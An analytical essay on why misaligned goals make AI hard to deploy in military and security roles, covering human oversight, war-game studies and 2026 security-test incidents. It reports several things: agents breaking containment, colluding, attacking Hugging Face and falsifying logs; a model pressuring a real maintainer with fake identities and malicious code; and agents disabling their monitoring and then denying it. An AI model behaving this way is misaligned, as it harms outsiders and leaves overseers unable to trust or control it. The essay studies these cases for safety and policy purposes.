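### Designers, commanders and users

Someone who builds a system for their own use knows roughly what they left out of the specification. In security work, Scharre and Horowitz write, the designer is often neither the one who decides to field the system nor the one who uses it. The user may therefore misread its output. They cite the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots did not understand the information from their automated aircraft. According to Breaking Defense, many military operators are 18 and fresh from training, and officers often move to another post before they have mastered the equipment.

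Dividing the work among several people can cause misunderstanding, and it also affects the goal the system is given. On the office network, a contractor writes the score, a commander approves the purchase expecting infections to fall, and the recruiters find that they cannot log in. None of them has made an unreasonable decision. The recruiters know what has gone wrong but cannot change the score, and the contractor, who could, may have moved on to other work. Christiano defines alignment in terms of what the operator wants, but that does not settle which of these people the system should have served.

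Armed forces have always used equipment that somebody else designed, and they have training, manuals and a chain of command to cope with it. These work best when the designer can describe what the equipment will do, as in a rifle manual, which can be nearly complete. When a system finds its own methods, the designer cannot include in the manual any that they have not yet discovered.

### Mistakes that nobody can take back

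In 2012 a fault in the trading programs of Knight Capital, a US financial firm, caused 4 million erroneous trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm $460 million. Scharre and Horowitz use the case to show that even fairly simple programs can behave unpredictably. The cause was a malfunction, not a misaligned goal, but the case shows how quickly an automated system can do damage. The programs made nearly 1,500 bad trades a second, so a supervisor who needed ten seconds to react could not have prevented the first 15,000 or so.

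Financial regulators have installed circuit breakers to limit sudden crashes in share prices. These suspend trading in a share when its price moves too fast, and more than 1,200 of them tripped on one day in 2015. In a commentary in Foreign Policy (2018), CNAS pointed out that battlefields have no such devices and warned of a "flash war". EFF made a similar comparison. People can generally recover from a cascade of failures in financial markets or on the internet, but perhaps not from one in systems that select targets or respond automatically to incoming missiles.

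Armed forces have nevertheless used fast automatic weapons for decades. EFF itself lists the Phalanx gun that defends ships, the Trophy system that protects vehicles from incoming fire, and the Harpy, which loiters in the air until it finds a target. A human crew would often be too slow to stop a missile. The Congressional Research Service says that the Patriot and another missile-defence system have shown the value of quick reactions.

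Phalanx and Trophy have a narrow task, few possible actions, and a fairly good measure of success, which is whether the missile hit the ship or vehicle. They are evidence that bounded automation can work, but much weaker evidence about a system that plans its own methods. Lewis proposed starting with easy settings, such as underwater warfare and air defence, where civilians are rare or easy to identify, and moving to harder ones as experience grows. But the Patriot shootdowns happened in air defence, so even the easy settings can be dangerous.

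The seriousness of a mistake depends at least as much on the system's role as on the system itself. If a system locks users out of a network, an administrator can restore access in an hour or so, but the deaths caused by a missile hitting an airliner are irreversible.

### Whether a human supervisor is enough

The usual answer to these problems is to keep a person in charge. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes three arrangements. With a human "in the loop", the machine stops after each task and waits for approval. With a human "on the loop", it carries on unless the operator intervenes. With a human "out of the loop", nobody supervises it or can intervene.

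Danzig considered the benefit of keeping humans in the loop "little and declining". One reason is that the supervisor depends on the machine for information. Pilots and ships' captains now rarely see the enemy directly and rely instead on computers' interpretations of radar, sonar and satellite data. Breaking Defense gives the example of a cybersecurity system that blames Russia for a North Korean attack on the US electrical grid, leaving a person to decide whether to retaliate against the wrong country.

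A supervisor can catch more of a system's errors with a separate source of information. Suppose a system recommends the wrong target in 2 cases out of 100. A supervisor who has separate information and catches nine out of ten errors reduces the rate to 0.2 in 100, while one who looks at the same faulty data and catches only one in ten reduces it to 1.8.

The supervisor may also lack time or any real alternative. In the first Patriot shootdown, the computer classed the British jet as hostile and the crew did not override it in time. Danzig pointed out that in 1914 the German Kaiser asked whether he could fight Russia without involving France. His generals told him the mobilisation plans were too complex to change, so he had only one option even though he had the authority to decide.

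Later writers have mostly shared Danzig's worry without going as far. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on machines and hand over judgements they ought to make themselves. In a report on nuclear security, the non-profit NTI (2025) relays its advisers' concern that a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient, because AI can undermine the information people use to make decisions.

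The case for human supervision is stronger when supervision covers more than the final approval. Scharre and Horowitz recommend human oversight because a person can halt a system when circumstances change and it begins to fail. Lewis agreed with Danzig that a human finger on the trigger is a poor safeguard, but concluded that people should exercise judgement throughout target selection. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan changed its procedures so that soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure. For example, planners first established what normal civilian life in an area looked like. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions.

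A machine might also supervise the human. Geist and Lohn suggest that a proven AI adviser could reduce human error in a nuclear crisis. Participants in their workshops disagreed about whether leaders would or should listen to one, apparently along generational lines. Reluctance to let a machine make the decision itself is probably stronger. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch to a machine, but AI can make war more likely through arms races, miscalculation and speed.

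Danzig's doubt therefore seems well founded when a person has seconds to approve a recommendation and sees only the system's own data. It is less convincing when people set the limits beforehand, have time to watch the results and get information from other sources. An administrator who looks only at the infection count will not notice that a network with zero infections also has no users, but one who also takes phone calls will soon find out. Such outside information can reveal a misaligned goal that the system's own figures don't show, as long as the supervisor's approval does not become part of the score. If it does, the score rewards whatever gets approved, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball.

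Danzig called for built-in safeguards, such as off switches, and for independent teams that look for ways a system could go wrong, because he did not want to rely on supervision. His example of a system with an off switch was Stuxnet, a computer worm that targeted Iran's nuclear programme and that its makers had set to shut down after a certain time.

### Withholding the system, or limiting it

The 2018 papers recommended different responses. EFF came closest to the strict conclusion, advising militaries to keep machine learning away from target selection, fire control and most command and intelligence work for the near future and perhaps longer. It recommended using AI for logistics, maintenance and defensive cybersecurity. The last is perhaps surprising, because Scharre and Horowitz's example comes from that field. But it fits the aim of avoiding catastrophic mistakes, because an office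 network can usually be restored if its defence fails. The advice fits that aim less well when the network runs a hospital or an air-defence system.

Danzig assumed the US would keep building such technologies and would lose control of some of them, so he wanted the country to prepare for accidents and design systems that can recover. Scharre and Horowitz recommended more government investment in AI safety and expected that progress there could reduce some of the risks.

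Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, questioned whether people were worrying about the right things. He recalled that the head of the oil company BP had made employees put lids on their coffee cups three years before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Lewis examined the most common fears about military AI, which were that it would destroy the world, break the law, leave nobody accountable or fail to tell civilians from combatants. He judged the practical risk from these to be low, partly because a weapon is only one part of a larger process with other checks. This judgment does not settle the malware example, because a narrow system that competently pursues a badly chosen measure does not quite fit any of those fears. But his point about checks in the larger process does apply to it.

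Tight limits are a compromise between using a system freely and doing without it. Suppose the network defence may disconnect at most 3 computers an hour without approval, and people take two hours to notice a mistake and stop it. It can then disconnect at most 6 of the 100 computers. This limits the harm however bad its goal is, provided it has no other way to stop people working, and nobody needs to know the loophole beforehand to work out the limit. But the same limit would make the system nearly useless against a virus that infects 50 computers in an hour, which is when a fast automatic defence would be most valuable.

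That drawback strengthens the objection that rivals will deploy such systems anyway. Scharre and Horowitz thought even responsible countries were unlikely to wait for solutions. They pointed out that governments use computers even though everyone knows computers are vulnerable to hacking. In his article on the balance of power, Horowitz added that countries tend to assume the worst about their competitors' progress in AI because they can't easily see it, as they could see an aircraft carrier under construction.

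This prediction is plausible, but it is weaker as a reason to hurry, because it shows that holding back has disadvantages without showing that the system works. CNAS argued in a 2019 Foreign Affairs commentary that the belief in a race is itself the danger, since it leads every country to rush out unsafe systems. Danzig expected other countries to have lower safety standards than the US and wanted the US to help its opponents avoid accidents through shared reporting, common contingency plans and treaties. EFF agreed that the US would be worse off if Russia deployed weapons that reacted unexpectedly to situations missing from their training data, and recommended publishing safety research so that rivals could use it too.

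## What happened when AI was given security work

Researchers argued in 2018 that misaligned goals would make AI hard to use in security roles, but they took most of their examples from games and financial markets. Of the first two military examples after that, one came from a flight simulator and the other turned out to be imaginary. But in July 2026, AI agents working on security tests attacked real organisations and people, and investigators could read the agents' written reasoning.

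### Head-on attacks in a simulated dogfight

In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs flew simulated F-16 fighters at close range. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), a program from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat seven other companies' programs and then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0.

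According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, the program defeated its rivals by turning towards them at once, flying straight at them while firing, and veering away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Human pilots in training contests are not normally allowed to come within 500 feet of each other or attack head-on.

The tactic can break that rule without being a loophole. The rule presumably exists because a collision in training kills friendly pilots for nothing. An air force at war might accept the risk, particularly for an aircraft with nobody on board. The head-on attack could then count as a discovery, because the people who set the task would still use it once they understood it. For an aircraft with a pilot, the answer depends on how often the attack ends in a collision, which a 5–0 score in a simulator doesn't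 measure.

The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) raises a more serious doubt by pointing out that a program in a simulation has perfect information, which no pilot has in combat. It quotes an officer with the call sign Animal, who noticed peculiar behaviour in the fight and thought the program might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact". Hitting an aircraft during a head-on pass probably depends on knowing exactly where it is, so if the tactic fails with real sensors, it exploited a loophole in the simulator.

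DARPA and the Air Force then tested AI programs in flight. In September 2023 a program flew a modified F-16 against another F-16 flown by a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the modified aircraft could take over, though DARPA later said they never had to. DARPA did not say which aircraft won.

### The drone that turned on its operator

In 2023 newspapers around the world reported that a US Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* traces the story to a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in Britain, where Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described what sounded like a real test. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, and it killed its operator because he or she sometimes forbade a strike. When its trainers took points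 away for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

Hamilton then told the society he "mis-spoke". The simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military, according to the update to The War Zone's *Artificial intelligence enabled drone went full Terminator in Air Force test*. Hamilton said the Air Force had never run it and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

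The story is not evidence of how drones behave, because it is a thought experiment and its inventor chose the ending. It does illustrate why closing one loophole can leave another open. But the designer in the story makes the fairly basic mistake of giving points for strikes that the operator has forbidden. If only approved strikes earned points, the drone would gain nothing by killing the operator. It might still gain by misleading the operator about the target, which would be less dramatic but harder to notice.

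### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Whether a country has achieved its aims in a crisis is much harder to score than a dogfight. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated a world of eight countries and had each of five language models play all eight for 14 turns. All five models tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

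*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, including GPT-5.2. On its escalation scale, 125 and above means nuclear threats and alerts, 450 and above means the use of tactical nuclear weapons, and 1,000 means strategic nuclear war. Every model made nuclear threats, but they used tactical weapons less often and rarely started a strategic war. One model used tactical weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and never started a strategic war in them. Models that were losing sometimes scaled back their attacks, but none offered even a symbolic concession.

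GPT-5.2 twice ended up in strategic war (1,000) without choosing it. It chose a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign (725) in the other, and a random element in the game raised both to 1,000. Stopping just short of the worst outcome is a reasonable plan only if there are no accidents. If a final warning had a 5 percent chance of accidentally turning into a war, a government that issued 14 warnings would have about an even chance of starting a war (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51).

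*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports an August experiment that changed only the language of the question. Two invented countries compete for a resource called oranium, and in every round each picks a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch. Only the model's side has nuclear weapons, so a launch wins the game without retaliation. The researchers wrote the first nine rounds, with tension rising throughout, and nine models each decided the tenth. The rest of the paper's title is advice to ask in Japanese, which implies that models were less likely to recommend a launch in that language.

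This design isolates the effect of language very well. A model that launches in one language and holds back in another shows a kind of brittleness, because its decision depends on something that should not matter. The result is weaker evidence of a misaligned goal, because the rules reward a launch and nobody told the models which answer the researchers wanted. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A model that launches in such a game might still refuse to advise a government to launch.

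The 2018 argument also needs a comparison with people. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and others compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the US and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected the models strongly. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such tests to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

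### Seven hundred agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a specific weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models.

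Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they trace the episode to tasks that were accidentally impossible because the specified weakness did not let anyone in. Agents given these tasks began looking for a way to cheat.

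Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify anyone who obtained the flag in an unintended way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the scorer would have accepted the flag. The agents' mistake was understandable, though. A reader in the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* pointed out that the published version of the test does include the check.

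METR concluded that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly to see other runs of the test and learn from them how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. This resembles the reward-seeking found in some versions of o3, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The 2018 reports warned about opponents who study a system's score, but in this case the system itself was doing the studying. Because the agents didn't know how the scorer worked, they went further than they would have if it had an open loophole.

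Some agents also took on the job of recruiting others that had little computing budget left. They persuaded these recruits to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own chances but inform the group. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the result as a sprawling hierarchy with its own management rules.

The episode fits the warning that copies of a program can all fail together. When the attack began, 533 agents had been exchanging messages for at least four hours. More than 90 percent of them joined in, although agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. But one agent read about the attack, wrote "This is malicious activity, I should avoid it", and stayed out. Another, which had helped to start the attack, vetoed a plan to deceive people.

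At least a fifth of the agents in METR's data intended to tamper with the record of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records contained falsified entries. All the falsifications the investigators noticed were small tests. The stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not a human reader, but a person who relied on those records would also have been misled.

METR lists several limits on the investigation. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the seven questions in advance, and could remove non-public information from the text. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The investigators could not question the internal model that was mainly responsible. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part, because there were about 1,300 very long records to read. One of the AI assistants they used described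 a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive.

A critic in the forum discussion argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. METR had already stated that OpenAI was very forthcoming and had removed nothing important without saying so. OpenAI also invited the team back twice to fill gaps in the data. The account of the agents' stated reasons seems solid, since it draws on thousands of messages as well as the agents' reasoning. It remains unexplained why training produced agents with such reasons. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day. METR did not see that report beforehand or check its claims.

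### A British test that reached a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models had to solve a challenge in a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test.

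Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs out of 43 (21 percent) by the company's model Claude Mythos 5. The tenth was one of 35 runs (3 percent) by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code ran it in isolation and, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), warned the project. AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

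According to AISI, the agent was trying to finish its task. Some prompts contained an error that made the agent believe no permitted solution existed. AISI had also not told the agent to leave outsiders alone, because it thought a model with alignment training would not need that instruction. The error cannot be the whole explanation, since in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

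The overstepping began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on the 28th, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour. The means of stopping the agent worked, but for up to three days nobody knew that it needed stopping. Wiener described this situation in 1960.

### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a "persona" who was part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief caused the attack. They restarted the run from the point where the model was about to submit the code, and used a simulator to supply the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. During long tasks, a model receives a summary of its earlier work. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary that suggested or stated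 that the maintainer was a real person.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every sample, even after all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it stopped in 22 of 25 samples.

The model also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. It noticed, for example, that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first:

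P(file given a simulated maintainer) / P(file given a real maintainer) > 1.

Järviniemi and colleagues don't count the file as evidence either way, because real programmers use AI assistants too. All the invalid reasons they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that the model was motivated to finish the task, but they don't know enough about Mythos 5's training to confirm this.

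Bot Mutiny also reports results from Anthropic's own replays, which seem at first to conflict with AISI's. In replays from early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time. This fell to 13 percent when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the possible harm to outsiders into the model's earlier reasoning. In replays from the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped on its own only 2 percent of the time, and 5 percent after edits showing that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that the model becomes less likely to stop as the attack proceeds.

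The two sets of results are probably compatible, because AISI's replays began just before the model submitted the code, after it had settled on its plan. They don't quite establish that timing explains the difference, because Anthropic changed the model's own reasoning in the early replays, while AISI changed a summary. But both suggest that telling such an agent about a limit before it makes a plan works better than correcting it halfway through.

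### How common the behaviour is

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated security challenges and measured how often eight models tried to attack an outsider. When a model did not go through with an attack, they recorded the main reason it gave.

| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
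| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two rows have the same rate, but GPT-5.5's deserves less trust. The model mostly held back because it met or expected obstacles, so it might attack more if attacking were easier.

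Newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. AISI therefore cannot tell whether the improvement comes from better values or from better detection of tests. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32 percent may overstate what it would do on a real network.

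An earlier analysis by UK AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests, with no clear trend as models became more capable. AISI attributes the differences in how often models tried to cheat largely to how developers train them. This is mildly encouraging, because it means more capable models will not necessarily cheat more.

### Whether monitoring was the real failure

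Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, notes in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the incidents began differently. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected some tests to the internet, and AISI had done so deliberately. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said.

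Monitoring would have limited the damage, as Martin says, but the lack of it does not explain why the agents attacked anyone. The four earlier Claude incidents are the easiest to excuse because, as Anthropic explains, Claude had been told it had no internet access. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 had much better evidence that it was dealing with a real person.

Agents can also cause monitoring to fail. On 20 October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News (October 2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reports that one of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said that this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. A loosely worded instruction might explain why the agents weakened the monitoring, but it explains the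 denial less well. An agent that had lost track of its earlier actions could, however, deny them sincerely. The public knows of these cases only through OpenAI.

Motivated reasoning is also a problem for a monitor that reads what a model writes. Järviniemi and colleagues say that in a separate Mythos 5 incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed the attack because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable. Anthropic says the safeguards on its publicly released Claude Fable 5 would have immediately flagged the behaviour in the AISI incident. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI advises more broadly that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

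### What the US military requires

The Pentagon takes much the same approach in its main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring a human in the loop, since a commander can exercise judgment by choosing when and where to switch a weapon on.

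The directive requires realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt, and retesting after significant changes. A weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or request further instructions. Senior officials review most such weapons before development and again before fielding. Human-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against fast attacks are exempt, and the department can waive the review in an emergency.

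Limits on time and area work even if nobody has found the flaw in the goal, as does a cap on how many computers a network defence may disconnect. If separate equipment keeps a drone inside a five-kilometre square for half an hour, the drone cannot hit anything outside that square, whatever it learned in training. It can still hit the wrong thing inside, so the commander has to know who is there.

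In 2020 the Pentagon also adopted five ethical principles for AI. Under the "governable" principle, the department will build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in an unintended way. AISI's July test would have met the second requirement but failed the first for up to three days.

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber capabilities, and all of the 2026 incidents took place on computer networks. The directive therefore would not have covered a military version of any of them, although the ethical principles would have.

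### Where AI is in use

Despite this, AI is still used in security work. Russia and Ukraine both use drones with software that can keep tracking a target after jamming cuts the link to the operator. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a site, GenAI.mil, to give its roughly three million staff access to commercial chatbots. DefenseScoop reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026) that the department plans to unite its drone efforts under a new command and wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

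Network defence products such as Microsoft Defender can automatically isolate a computer or disable an account during an attack. Scharre and Horowitz imagined this kind of system locking out its users. Organisations do use such systems, but they limit them to a short list of actions that administrators can reverse. Administrators can also exempt particular accounts.

AI described as "hard to deploy" in weapons and network defence has mostly been deployed within limits. The advice to keep machine learning away from targeting for the time being did not prevail. Agents that plan their own methods over days have a worse record. The July attacks happened in tests, some with safeguards off and some with tasks that nobody could complete, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent in ordinary use would attack a stranger. But agents have also overstepped outside tests. OpenAI's agents weakened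 the company's monitoring after routine instructions, and Bot Mutiny mentions that Claude got round a paywall during an internal statistics project at Anthropic. The organisations running the July tests knew more about such agents than most armies do, yet they missed the problem for days.

The military record is also less complete. AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI published what went wrong within weeks or months, while armed forces have reasons to keep their failures secret. So a lack of reported cases of weapons gaming their goals is only weak evidence that there have been none.

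On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). The governments have not decided whether the text will be legally binding, and the US and Russia have resisted binding rules.
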